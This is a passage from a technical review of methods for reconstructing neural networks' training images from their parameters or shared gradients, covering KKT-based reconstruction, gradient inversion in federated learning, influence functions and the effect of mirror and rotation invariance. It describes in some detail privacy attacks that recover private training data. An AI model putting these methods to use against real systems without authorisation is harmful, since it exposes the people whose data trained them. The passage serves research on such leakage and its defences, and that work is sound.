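plus a penalty for negative weights and a penalty for pixels outside the range −1 to 1. The candidates start as random noise. The search requires neither photographs nor an image generator, and its only priors are the pixel range and a suitable brightness for the initial noise.

The number of training examples is unknown, so the search uses at least twice as many candidates as there are likely to be examples, with half in each class. Extra candidates do no harm, because their weights can fall to zero or they can duplicate other candidates.

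A ReLU neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, so the parameter gradient jumps when a candidate input crosses the boundary between the two states. The derivatives used in ordinary gradient descent contain no information about this jump. Haim and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the jump with a smooth curve when calculating the search direction.

### Twenty points and 500 images

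In the first test, the training set was 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels. The network had three layers, with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer. Starting from 100 random points, KKT-based reconstruction recovered all 20 training points, with a little noise. Maximising and minimising the network's output recovered only 7, all at local maxima or minima.

Haim and colleagues then trained one network to separate odd from even digits, using 500 images from MNIST, and another to separate animals from vehicles, using 500 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The networks classified 88.0% and 77.6% of new images correctly. From each network, the search recovered dozens of training images that were slightly noisy but easy to recognise. For comparison, they made 40,000 images for each network by maximising or minimising its output. These were noisy or blurry and mostly alike, and probably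 showed something like the average of each class. They also displayed the first-layer weights as pictures, but no more than three or four resembled a training image.

The comparison is convincing because both methods used the same networks and the training images provided a definite standard of success. But the reconstructions look better than an outsider could have made them, because Haim and colleagues used the real training images to select them. They ran 100 searches per network, which produced about 100,000 candidates, and picked the best matches. This is a reasonable way to show that the parameters contain the images, but someone without the training images would still have to work out which candidates were real.

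As the theory predicts, the images that were reconstructed well were on or near the margin. The method also worked on a network that was not homogeneous because it had biases in every layer, so the theorem's conditions are not strict requirements in practice. Recovery became harder as the training set grew, and it was worse when the first layer's parameters were initialised at the usual size instead of very small.

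This method recovers some of the examples that shaped the whole network, but it does not show what a particular hidden neuron detects, which activation maximisation is meant to reveal.

### More classes and other losses

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to networks with more than two classes. Such a network has one output for each class, and the margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the highest of the other outputs. The search succeeded with one weight per example, using only the wrong class with the highest output. It failed with the more obvious extension, which uses a separate weight for every example and every wrong class.

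They trained a two-class network and a ten-class network on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. They counted a training image as well recovered if its reconstruction scored above 0.4 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By this standard, they recovered 40 photographs from the two-class network and 101 from the ten-class network. They suggest that networks with more classes have more examples on the margin.

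Their other extension uses weight decay, a common training technique that adds a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero, which gives

θ = −(1/μ) Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss for example i with respect to the network's output. The parameters are again a weighted sum of parameter gradients, but this derivation requires neither homogeneity nor the logistic loss. With weight decay, Buzaglo and colleagues also reconstructed images from a convolutional network and from networks trained to predict numbers instead of classes. An earlier version of the work, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023), reports that weight decay makes reconstruction possible with ordinary starting parameters too.

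The largest training set in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* had 5,000 examples. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) point out in *ImpMIA* that most reconstructions of this kind still involve simple networks and at most a few thousand examples.

### Merging and splitting examples

Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search found real training images, since nothing guaranteed that the equation for θ had only one solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equation often has infinitely many solutions.

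Their proof uses a property of ReLU networks. As long as an input changes without switching any neuron on or off, the parameter gradient has the form Ax + c, where the matrix A and the vector c don't change. Within such a region, the equation depends only on the total weight of the examples and on their weighted mean, which allows two operations:

- **Merging** replaces two examples that have the same label and the same active neurons with their weighted mean, which receives the sum of their weights.
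- **Splitting** replaces one example with two examples on opposite sides of it, and divides its weight so that the weighted mean stays the same.

For instance, if (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same label, the same active neurons and a weight of ½ each, they can merge into (2, 2) with a weight of 1. Likewise, (2, 2) can split into (3, 1) and (1, 3). Neither change affects how well the two sides of the equation match, so the objective does not favour the real examples.

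Splitting usually cannot go very far, because the new examples must keep the same neurons active. But Refael and colleagues prove that there is no limit for a network with one hidden layer if the training examples don't span the whole input space. Suppose the top-left pixel is 0 in every training image. The weights of each hidden neuron are a weighted sum of training images, so its weight for that pixel is also 0. Each image can then be split into two copies, with that pixel set to 1,000 in one and −1,000 in the other. Neither change affects any neuron, so both copies have the same margin as the original, and even knowing the margin would not help to reject them.

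Excluding such solutions requires a prior. The pixel range that Haim and colleagues used rules out 1,000 and −1,000, though not 0.5 and −0.5.

Refael and colleagues also tested how much the prior matters in practice. They trained a network on 500 random points at a distance of 1 from the origin, then started the search at various distances from the origin. All the searches reached almost the same loss, between 330 and 332, but those that started further from the correct distance ended further from the training points. This shows that candidates can match the parameters about equally well without being equally close to the data, although these candidates are not the exact alternative solutions in the theorem because the loss never reached zero.

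In another test, they added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images and searched without a prior. Adding 0.5 left only vague traces of the training images in the results, and adding 5 left nothing recognisable. Many results looked like averages of several training images, as expected from merging.

These findings show that the equation for θ is not enough to identify the training data. This is less of an obstacle to reconstructing ordinary images, because anyone attempting it probably knows the range of pixel values. Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret constant to the training data as a defence, but acknowledge that the network itself might reveal where the data lie.

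### When the equation identifies the data

Whether the equation has a unique solution depends strongly on the activation function. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose neurons output a power tᵏ of their total input t, instead of max(0, t).

| Activation | What the equation for θ can determine |
|---|---|
| t | the weighted sum of the examples, Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ |
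| t² | the matrix Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ |
| t³ or a higher power | the individual examples on the margin, under further conditions |

For each pair of pixels, the matrix for t² contains the weighted sum of their products over the examples. This still doesn't identify the examples. With equal weights and labels, the images (3, 1) and (1, 3) give the same matrix as (2.83, 2.83) and (1.41, −1.41), because in both cases each pixel's squared values add up to 10 and the products of the two pixels add up to 6.

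With t³, the equation involves products of three pixel values, which can distinguish these pairs. Shen and colleagues prove that the examples on the margin are then almost always recoverable if they all have length 1, none is a combination of the others, and the network is wide enough. The required width, which they describe as moderate, grows quickly with input size. For t³ and images of 784 pixels, their condition requires at least 307,720 hidden neurons, compared with 1,000 per layer in the digit experiments.

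This is consistent with the results on merging and splitting, which rely on ReLU being piecewise linear. Splitting (2, 2) into (3, 1) and (1, 3) leaves the average of the first pixel at 2, but raises the average of its cube from 8 to 14, so a t³ network can detect the change. The theorem does not explain the success of Haim and colleagues, because their networks used ReLU.

Even when the solution is unique, the search may not find it. When Shen and colleagues ran the method of Haim and colleagues on 500 images, the loss fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved and then became worse. The team reduced this problem by occasionally splitting a candidate in two when the curvature indicated that doing so would lower the loss. Splitting, which creates false solutions in ReLU networks, can therefore also help a stuck search.

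Stronger guarantees are available when the starting parameters are known. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) consider networks with a fixed, random first layer and a trained second layer. If the network is wide enough and some technical conditions hold, then with high probability the best solution has a candidate close to every training example. The required width is smaller if the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and the search stays within it.

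This is consistent with the proof by Refael and colleagues that data of this kind make the solution more ambiguous, because their false solutions lie outside the subspace to which the other search is restricted. Tansley and colleagues also found that the subspace can be estimated from how the first-layer weights change when that layer is trained too. This fits the equation for wⱼ, in which each neuron's weights are a sum of training examples. The parameters may therefore supply part of the prior that the search needs.

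### The choice of optimiser

The equation for θ assumes training by gradient descent, but most large networks are trained with other optimisers. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that two popular optimisers, Adam and Muon, lead to different margin problems. Each problem is to find the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1, but the measure of size depends on the optimiser. For gradient descent, it is the ordinary norm ‖θ‖. For Adam, it is the largest absolute value of any parameter. For Muon, which is designed for weight matrices, it is the largest factor by which any of the matrices can stretch a vector.

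*Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) shows that reconstruction has less information to use when a network is trained with Muon than with gradient descent. With gradient descent, the weighted sum of gradients must point in exactly the same direction as the parameters θ, so every parameter provides information. With Muon, the sum must match only the directions that each matrix stretches most. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this typically fixes 1,998 numbers instead of about a million.

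Adam's condition is much weaker. The sum must be zero except at the parameters with the largest absolute value, where it must be zero or have the same sign as the parameter. For example, whether the parameters are (0.5, −0.5, 0.2) or (0.5, −0.5, 0.1), the first entry of the sum must be at least zero, the second at most zero, and the third exactly zero. The exact parameter values therefore narrow down the training examples much less.

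Habani and colleagues trained networks on 500 images with each optimiser and adapted the search to that optimiser's condition. The table gives the average SSIM of the 30 best reconstructions made without an image prior.

| Training images | Muon | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

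Adam's low scores fit the theory, and they stayed below 0.35 with all five priors that Habani and colleagues tried. However, the experiments tested only searches based on these conditions, so a different method might recover more. The mathematical results on Adam and Muon also assume smooth networks, whereas the tested networks used ReLU. The networks labelled Muon used Muon only for the matrix between the two hidden layers and gradient descent for the rest.

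Muon's lead over gradient descent is more surprising, since Muon's condition fixes fewer numbers. Habani and colleagues attribute the lead to Muon's speed. Their networks reached a very low training loss within 10,000 steps with Muon, but needed about a million with gradient descent, which approaches its final direction slowly. When they trained networks on only 100 photographs to an extremely low loss and used the pixel-range prior, Muon scored 0.70, gradient descent 0.62 and Adam 0.15.

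### Does longer training help or hinder recovery?

Researchers disagree about whether training a network for longer makes its training data easier to recover. Haim and colleagues argue that it does, because the parameters come closer to satisfying the equation the search depends on. Habani and colleagues use the same reasoning when they attribute the Muon optimiser's scores to its speed. Refael and colleagues conclude instead that networks trained more extensively are less vulnerable, even though Refael also co-wrote the paper on optimisers.

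Refael and colleagues argue that incomplete training limits the false solutions. Before training has converged, the neurons' weights may still contain traces of their random starting values, which are not combinations of training examples. If they do, a candidate that moves away from the data will eventually switch a neuron on or off, which limits how far an example can split. As training continues, these traces become relatively smaller and the limit moves outwards. In directions at right angles to all the training examples, halving the error in the equation for θ doubles the distance their theorem guarantees.

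Longer training makes the real examples fit the equation better, but it can also allow false solutions to lie further away. If the search uses a good prior, the better fit should matter more because the prior excludes many of the distant solutions, but without a prior those solutions could matter more.

The experiments don't settle how training time affects reconstruction. Haim and colleagues write that more training improved their reconstructions, yet the quality was very similar when they trained networks for 10,000 rounds instead of a million. This was true for CIFAR-10 even though the shorter training left the training loss about 1,000 times higher. The main experiments of Refael and colleagues vary the prior, not the length of training. In the comparison by Habani and colleagues, the gap between Muon and gradient descent also varied with the number of training images and the layer sizes,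 so it does not isolate the effect of training time. A clearer test would be to save copies of one network at several stages of training and try to reconstruct the data from each, with and without a prior.

### Testing images that are already available

The equation for θ is much easier to solve when the goal is to test whether particular images were in the training set. Golbari and colleagues start with a collection of images that includes at least some of the training set. They compute the parameter gradient for each image, then adjust only the weights λᵢ until the weighted sum of gradients matches θ as closely as possible. Images with large weights are likely to be training examples.

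Because the images are now fixed, the unknown weights only multiply known gradients in the equation. If there are fewer images than parameters and no gradient is a linear combination of the others, at most one set of weights satisfies the equation exactly. Fixing the images avoids the false solutions that arise from changing the candidates, but it cannot recover an image outside the candidate set.

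Golbari and colleagues also include the mirror image of every candidate, because training often uses flipped copies. The weights can show which version the network was trained on only if the two versions have different parameter gradients. In a network with built-in invariance to flips, those gradients are identical.

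## Do parameter gradients escape the symmetry?

Whether parameter gradients escape the symmetry depends on how the network became invariant. If the architecture guarantees the invariance, an input and its transformed copies have the same parameter gradient, so a search based on these gradients can't distinguish orientations any better than activation maximisation can. If the network learned the invariance from data, the gradients can differ even where the outputs are equal. But this difference often doesn't help recover a training image's original orientation, because the usual way to teach a network an invariance is to train it on every version of each image.

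### Two networks that compute the same function

Suppose a one-weight network for two-pixel images computes w(x₁ + x₂), and a two-weight network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If training ends at w = 1 in the first and w₁ = w₂ = 1 in the second, both networks output x₁ + x₂, so swapping the pixels never changes the result.

| Network | Output at (3, 1) | Output at (1, 3) | Parameter gradient at (3, 1) | Parameter gradient at (1, 3) |
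|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two-weight | 4 | 4 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

The two images have different gradients in the two-weight network because the gradients depend on the network's output at slightly different parameters. Raising w₁ to 1.1 gives 4.3 for (3, 1) and 4.1 for (1, 3), so the invariance breaks as soon as the weights are unequal. Raising w to 1.1 in the one-weight network gives 4.4 for both images, and no value of w can break the symmetry.

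Elbaz and colleagues prove the general version. The derivative of the output with respect to the parameter θᵢ is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of

[f(x; θ + εeᵢ) − f(x; θ)] / ε,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If the invariance is built in, replacing x with gx changes neither term, so the limit is the same and ∇_θ f(gx; θ) = ∇_θ f(x; θ). The proof needs the network to be invariant at θ + εeᵢ as well as at θ. Learned invariance doesn't provide this, even when it is exact, as it is in the two-weight network at (1, 1).

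### The orbit, but not the member

Since the gradients are equal, transforming any candidate leaves the objective of KKT-based reconstruction unchanged. The weights of the candidates become ambiguous too, because

λ₁∇_θ f(x; θ) + λ₂∇_θ f(gx; θ) = (λ₁ + λ₂)∇_θ f(x; θ).

Only the total weight of an image and its mirror image matters, and the equation cannot determine how to divide it between them.

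Parameter gradients can differ between inputs that produce the same output. For example, the invariant network w₁(x₁ + x₂) + w₂x₁x₂ with weights (1, 0) outputs 4 for (3, 1), (5, −1) and (2, 2), but its parameter gradients there are (4, 3), (4, −5) and (4, 4). Each gradient consists of the sum and product of the pixel values, which determine the two values but not their order. The gradient therefore identifies the input's orbit, but not which member of it the network received.

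A hidden unit can distinguish the two candidates, since hidden units need not be invariant. In the averaged two-pixel network, the unit max(0, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂) with θ = (2, −1) is active at (3, 1) and inactive at (1, 3), so its parameter gradient is (3, 1) at the first and (0, 0) at the second. But this difference can't show which candidate was in the training set, because the trained weights contain no trace of that.

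### Training ignores orientation

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, prove this for networks with built-in equivariance, which includes built-in invariance. Take a training set of images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and transform each image by its own gᵢ, chosen in any way at all. For an invariant classifier,

ℓ(f(gᵢxᵢ; θ), yᵢ) = ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) for every θ,

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Adding up the examples shows that the total loss is the same function of θ for both training sets. Its gradient is therefore the same everywhere, and two training runs that start at the same parameters and use the same step sizes stay identical at every step. As Lawrence and colleagues note, most other optimisation methods also give identical results, because the loss itself is unchanged.

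For equivariant networks, whose outputs transform along with the input, the proof also requires a loss that stays the same when the prediction and the correct answer undergo the same transformation. Squared error meets this requirement for rotations, for example when a network predicts the direction of a force.

Each of the 500 digits can be mirrored or not, so there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰ versions of the training set. Training on any of them from the same random seed leads to the same weights, apart from rounding errors, so no method that reads only the weights can determine which version was used, whatever its objective. Saved copies of the network from earlier in training would not help, because they are also the same for every version.

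However, the theorem covers only the inputs the network receives. If a program cuts ten columns off the left side of every image before training, mirroring the originals changes which part of each image is lost, and this may change the weights.

Orientation is often real information in the data. Lawrence and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell original examples from randomly rotated ones. On handwritten digits rotated by quarter-turns, it was right about 87% of the time, close to the best possible score of 87.5%, since one random quarter-turn in four leaves the digit unchanged. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, it scored 98%. The software that generated those molecules can align them in a standard way by default, and this convention is easy to detect in the data. A network with built-in rotation symmetry would have no trace of the convention in its weights after training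 on QM9.

An earlier result covers a wider range of transformations. In *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, Wang, Walters and Yu (2020) designed equivariant networks to forecast fluid flows and ocean currents. They prove that such a network learns the same thing from an example and its transformed copy, except that the copy may count more or less than the original. Rotated copies count the same, so adding them to the training data has no benefit. For changes of scale, their loss grows with the size of the quantities involved, and an example scaled up by a factor of two counts double. The network's weights could therefore retain some trace of scale, though they retain none of orientation.

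### What learned invariance leaves behind

The two simple networks also show what happens during training. Suppose all the training images are labelled +1 and training finds the smallest weights that give every image a margin of at least 1, as in the theory behind KKT-based reconstruction.

| Training images | One-weight network | Two-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | ¼ | (0.3, 0.1) |
| (1, 3) | ¼ | (0.1, 0.3) |
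| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | ¼ | (¼, ¼) |

The one-weight network ends up with the same weight every time. When the two-weight network trains on only one version of the image, its weights point towards that version, but the network isn't invariant. It becomes invariant when it trains on both versions, but then there is no single correct orientation to recover.

Once the two-weight network is symmetric, training on both versions keeps it symmetric. The gradients at (3, 1) and (1, 3) average to (2, 2), so each step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) describes a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions on the architecture and loss, a network that starts with exactly symmetric layers and trains equally on all transformed copies keeps its layers symmetric and follows the same path as a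 network whose architecture enforces the symmetry.

However, this path can be unstable, so a small initial asymmetry may grow. Nordenfors and Flinth prove that a sufficiently strong penalty on the asymmetric part of the weights pulls the network back to exact symmetry. They tested this with small convolutional networks that started near symmetric weights, using digit images and quarter-turns. With a very weak penalty, networks trained with augmentation still drifted away from symmetry. With a stronger penalty, they stayed close to it, while networks trained without augmentation drifted considerably.

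Averaging many networks hides the difference between built-in and learned invariance. The mean output of augmented networks is symmetric. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, for squared-error losses and in the limit of infinite width, this mean converges to the mean output of networks with built-in symmetry, up to small corrections that depend on the step size. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs. In the two-weight network, the kernel is 10 when (3, 1) or (1, 3) is paired with itself, but 6 when the two are paired with each other. In the one-weight network, it is 16 for every pairing. The means of many networks can therefore agree even though an individual augmented network still has different parameter gradients for the two versions of an input.

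### Why full augmentation makes the question moot

Under full augmentation, every transformation in the group is equally likely, so the loss for a training image x is the average of ℓ(f(gx; θ), y) over all g. If the original image had been hx, the average would contain the same terms in a different order. The two images therefore give the same loss at every θ, even if the network has no symmetry. Lawrence and colleagues write that augmentation means the orientation is "literally thrown away".

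Most programs pick a random transformation each time they use an image, rather than training on every transformed copy at once. After one pass through the data, the network has seen each image in only one orientation, and it may well be possible to recover that orientation from the weights. But the program chose it at random with equal probabilities, so an upright original and a mirrored original were equally likely to appear upright in training. Finding an upright image in the weights is therefore no evidence about the original's orientation.

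Parameter gradients can therefore distinguish x from gx in such a network, but this doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which one was the training input. After many passes both were, so a reconstruction of either is correct.

If augmentation was incomplete, parameter gradients could reveal the orientation of some training photographs even when the network gives the same output for both orientations. For example, a company might flip most of its photographs but not those that contain text. The network could learn to ignore left and right almost everywhere, while its weights still reflect the one orientation in which it saw the photographs with text.

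Making mirrored copies rare is a less reliable way to preserve the original orientation. Each distinct image imposes one constraint in the margin problem, however often it appears, so the two-weight network would still approach (¼, ¼) after very long training. If training stopped earlier, the network could favour the more common version.

| How the network became invariant | Do the parameter gradients at x and gx differ? | Can the weights reveal the original orientation? |
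|---|---|---|
| Architecture | no | no |
| Full augmentation | usually | no |
| Incomplete augmentation | usually | possibly |

### Recovering an image from a shared gradient

Some attackers have access to a parameter gradient directly. In federated learning, several users train one network together without sharing their data. Each user computes the parameter gradient of the loss on private images and sends only this gradient to a server. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that the server can sometimes reconstruct the images pixel by pixel. The technique, known as gradient inversion, searches for an image x whose gradient matches the one that the user sent:

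minimise ‖∇_θ L(x, y) − ∇_θ L(x*, y)‖²,

where x* is the private image, y its label and L the loss. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, compared only the directions of the two gradients and added a total-variation penalty, which let them reconstruct larger photographs from deep networks.

Geiping and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, the input x can be computed from the parameter gradients without a search. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes θ·x + b before its nonlinearity, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to this sum. The gradient is δx for the weights and δ for the bias, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly, provided δ isn't zero.

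The same division gives a different result for an averaged neuron, ½[max(0, θ·x + b) + max(0, θ·gx + b)]. Let g be the swap and b = 0. The gradients below are of the neuron's output, because any factor from the loss cancels in the division.

| Weights θ | Gradient for θ | Gradient for b | Recovered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (3, 1) |
| (−1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | (1, 3) |
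| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 | (2, 2) |

Every row is the same whether the private image was (3, 1) or (1, 3). A neuron that is active for only one of the two copies returns that copy, so the neuron's weights determine the orientation of the recovered image. A neuron active for both returns the orbit average. This is consistent with the uniqueness proof, which concerns layers that process a single copy of the image.

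Geiping and colleagues made a similar comparison with convolutional networks. These networks usually pad the borders of an image with zeros, which gives them some information about position. With this padding, the reconstruction was good. Circular padding instead joins opposite edges of the image, which makes the network exactly invariant to shifts that wrap around. With circular padding, the reconstruction still contained the object, but it was broken into pieces and its location could not be determined. The comparison shows only one image, but the result is what the equality of parameter gradients predicts.

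Learned invariance had a weaker effect. When Geiping and colleagues inverted gradients from a ResNet-152 trained with augmentation, few objects kept their original position, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. They attribute this to the augmentation and conclude that the gradients lost only some information about location.

Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, met the same problem while recovering batches of up to 48 photographs from a ResNet-50. Searches from different random seeds found the right features but put them in different places, which the researchers attributed to the network's invariance to shifts. They then ran several searches together, aligned and averaged the images, and penalised each search for deviating from the average. This improved the results, probably because the network was only approximately invariant, so the images were scattered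 around the true position and their average was informative. If the network were exactly invariant, every position would match the gradient equally well, and the searches could converge on a position unrelated to the original.

Individual parameters can also break a symmetry. For example, a vision transformer marks where each image patch belongs by adding a list of numbers, called a position embedding, to it. Without these embeddings, the attention layers would treat the patches as an unordered set. *APRIL* (2021) shows that when the embeddings are learnable, their gradient equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the combined patch-and-position input, which helps an attacker reconstruct the image. It suggests using fixed embeddings or keeping their gradient private. Fixed embeddings remove this leak, but the network still receives each patch's position, so the gradients of its other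 parameters can still depend on how the patches are arranged.

Symmetry is only one source of ambiguity. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that in deep models with large images or batches, many different inputs produce similar gradients. It attributes most recent progress to easier test conditions and to priors such as pretrained image models. A prior can restore an upright orientation, but the orientation then comes from the prior, as it does in activation maximisation. Invariance also does little to protect privacy, because a face is still recognisable when mirrored.

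### Influence functions

Parameter gradients can also help to explain a prediction by tracing it to particular training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on a test example would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

I(z, z_test) = −∇_θ L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ L(z).

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and L(z) is the loss on example z at the trained parameters. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum. This isn't true of deep networks, but Koh and Liang still found the estimates useful for them. *Concept Influence* (2026) derives the same formula, which remains standard.

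With built-in invariance, transforming the training example or the test example changes neither gradient, so the influence stays the same. Koh and Liang also give a formula for replacing a training example z with a modified version z′. The effect on the parameters is proportional to

−H⁻¹[∇_θ L(z′) − ∇_θ L(z)],

which is zero if z′ is a transformed copy of z. Influence estimates are usually approximate, but this one is exactly right, because retraining on the transformed copy would lead to the same weights.

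The result is different for the two-weight network. Suppose the training set contains (3, 1) twice, with targets 5 and 3, and (1, 3) twice, with the same targets. Minimising the squared error gives the weights (1, 1). Now swap the pixels in the copy of (3, 1) whose target is 5. The formula predicts weights of (0.75, 1.25), and retraining gives about (0.58, 1.25). The prediction is rough because changing one example out of four is a large change, but it correctly shows that the orientation mattered. In the one-weight network, the weight is 1 before and after the swap.

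Koh and Liang propose using influence functions to find errors in training data. If the classifier is flip-invariant, influence functions cannot find accidentally mirrored X-rays, because a mirrored X-ray has exactly the same influence as the correct one, which also means the mistake did not harm the classifier.

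## What happened when both methods were tried on invariant networks?

In a network with built-in mirror invariance, an image and its mirrored copy produce the same output and the same parameter gradient. Activation maximisation and KKT-based reconstruction could still recover the image in one of the two orientations. Elbaz and colleagues tested both methods on invariant networks and usually recovered neither. Many of the results were nearly symmetric images, closer to the orbit average than to any version of a training image.

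### The experiments

Elbaz and colleagues took an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and made it invariant by averaging its output over a group. They used four groups:

- the identity alone, which leaves the network as it was and provides a baseline
- the identity and the left-right flip
- both flips and the half-turn, with the identity (four members)
- all eight symmetries of the square.

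The networks learned to separate odd from even digits. For each group, the researchers trained separate networks on 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 MNIST images, for 100,000 passes through the data, until the networks classified every training image correctly. They then ran each reconstruction method five times with different random seeds, using 1,000 candidates per run, half for each class. They later added networks that separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs.

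They scored the results by DSSIM, a measure of how much the structure of two images differs. Its usual definition, which *Unrecognizable Yet Identifiable* (2024) gives, is

DSSIM = (1 − SSIM)/2,

so identical images, which have an SSIM of 1, have a DSSIM of 0, and images with no structural similarity have a DSSIM of 0.5. Confusingly, Elbaz and colleagues cite another measure with the same abbreviation, which Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022) designed for climate simulations and which is higher for images that are more alike. But they state that a high score means dissimilar images, so they probably used the usual definition.

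The table gives the mean DSSIM (lower is better) for activation maximisation (AM), KKT-based reconstruction, and Elbaz and colleagues' two modified versions of the KKT method.

| Images | Group size | Training images | AM | KKT | KKT + SAME-GD | KKT + deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 50 | 0.482 | 0.464 | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| MNIST | 2 | 100 | 0.484 | 0.467 | 0.450 | 0.271 |
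| MNIST | 8 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.314 |
| MNIST | 8 | 100 | 0.494 | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.323 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50 | 0.446 | 0.346 | 0.369 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 100 | 0.463 | 0.371 | 0.370 | – |

### How bad are these scores?

On the digits, the two standard methods barely did better than chance. A DSSIM of 0.482 corresponds to an SSIM of 0.04, and 0.464 to 0.07. Haim and colleagues give an SSIM above 0.4 as an example of a good reconstruction, which is a DSSIM below 0.3. Only the version with the deep image prior reached that level on average, and only for the group of two.

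Elbaz and colleagues compared each result with every transformed copy of the training images, so a perfect 3 facing the wrong way would have scored 0. Ambiguity about orientation therefore cannot explain the high scores.

The KKT method beat activation maximisation in every row, but the gap was much larger for the photographs (about 0.1) than for the digits (about 0.02). Elbaz and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that noise lowers SSIM sharply where the true image is flat, as it is in the black background of a digit.

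For comparison, *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) lists DSSIM scores between 0.29 and 0.36 for the KKT method on ordinary networks. The CIFAR-10 score of 0.346 lies within that range, but the comparison is rough because the experimental conditions differ. It is therefore unclear how much invariance harmed the reconstruction of photographs. The evidence of harm is stronger for digits, because Elbaz and colleagues varied the group and kept the rest of the set-up the same. They report that larger groups and larger training sets both gave worse results, although the KKT score changed by less than 0.01 between groups of size two and eight.

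### Where the results gathered

To find out what the searches had produced, Elbaz and colleagues looked at each training image's orbitope, the set of all weighted averages of the members of its orbit, using non-negative weights that add up to one. For the two-pixel image (3, 1), the orbitope is the line segment from (3, 1) to (1, 3), whose midpoint, (2, 2), is the orbit average. For an F and the eight symmetries of the square, it is a solid shape with eight corners, one for each version of the F.

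They reported that many reconstructions lay on orbitopes. They then picked sample points across each true orbitope and counted how often each one was the closest to a reconstruction. The closest points clustered around the orbit average, and few were near the corners, where the training images are.

This count is weaker evidence than it seems. If "closest" means ordinary distance, a completely failed reconstruction would also count as closest to the orbit average, because the average has the smallest norm of all the points in the orbitope. For example, a blank image, (0, 0), is closer to (2, 2) than to any other point between (3, 1) and (1, 3). The same is true of noise unrelated to the training image. The reconstructed digits that Elbaz and colleagues display are better evidence, since many look symmetric.

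The scores also suggest that something besides averaging went wrong. Suppose a search returned the exact orbit average of a digit, and the digit's transformed copies were uncorrelated with one another. Applying the SSIM formula to the whole image, and ignoring the small constants that stabilise it, gives

SSIM = 2/(n + 1)

for an orbit with n members. The DSSIM would be 0.17 for a group of two and 0.39 for a group of eight, and lower still if the copies overlap, as a 3 and its mirror image do. The KKT method scored 0.464 and 0.471. Programs usually compute SSIM in small windows, which changes the numbers, but the gap for the group of two is probably too large for that to account for it. Noise must have contributed, or the mean may include many training images that the search did not find at all. Even in an ordinary network, the KKT method can recover only images on the margin.

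Averages are not unique to invariant networks either, since Refael and colleagues also got them from ordinary networks when they searched without a prior.

### Can a search gain symmetry?

Elbaz and colleagues write that it is "still unclear" why the standard methods fail. Simple calculations on much smaller networks can rule out some explanations and make others plausible, but they cannot show what happened in the experiments.

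The explanation that Elbaz and colleagues favour concerns gradient descent itself. They prove that a candidate's stabiliser, the set of transformations that leave it unchanged, can never shrink during a search. Suppose gx = x. Since the gradient of an invariant objective L transforms along with the input,

g(x − η∇L(x)) = gx − η∇L(gx) = x − η∇L(x).

The next candidate is therefore also unchanged by g. Once a candidate becomes perfectly symmetric, it must stay symmetric, and Elbaz and colleagues believe this contributes significantly to the outcome.

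However, the proof doesn't show that candidates become symmetric. The searches start from random noise, which has no symmetry, and with a smooth objective and small steps, the candidates cannot become symmetric in a finite number of steps. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that a gradient step is one-to-one if the step size is below 1/L, where L is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Suppose such a step took an asymmetric input x to a symmetric one. It would also take gx to the transformed version of that result, which is the same symmetric input. Two different inputs would then lead to the same result, which is impossible if the step is one-to-one.

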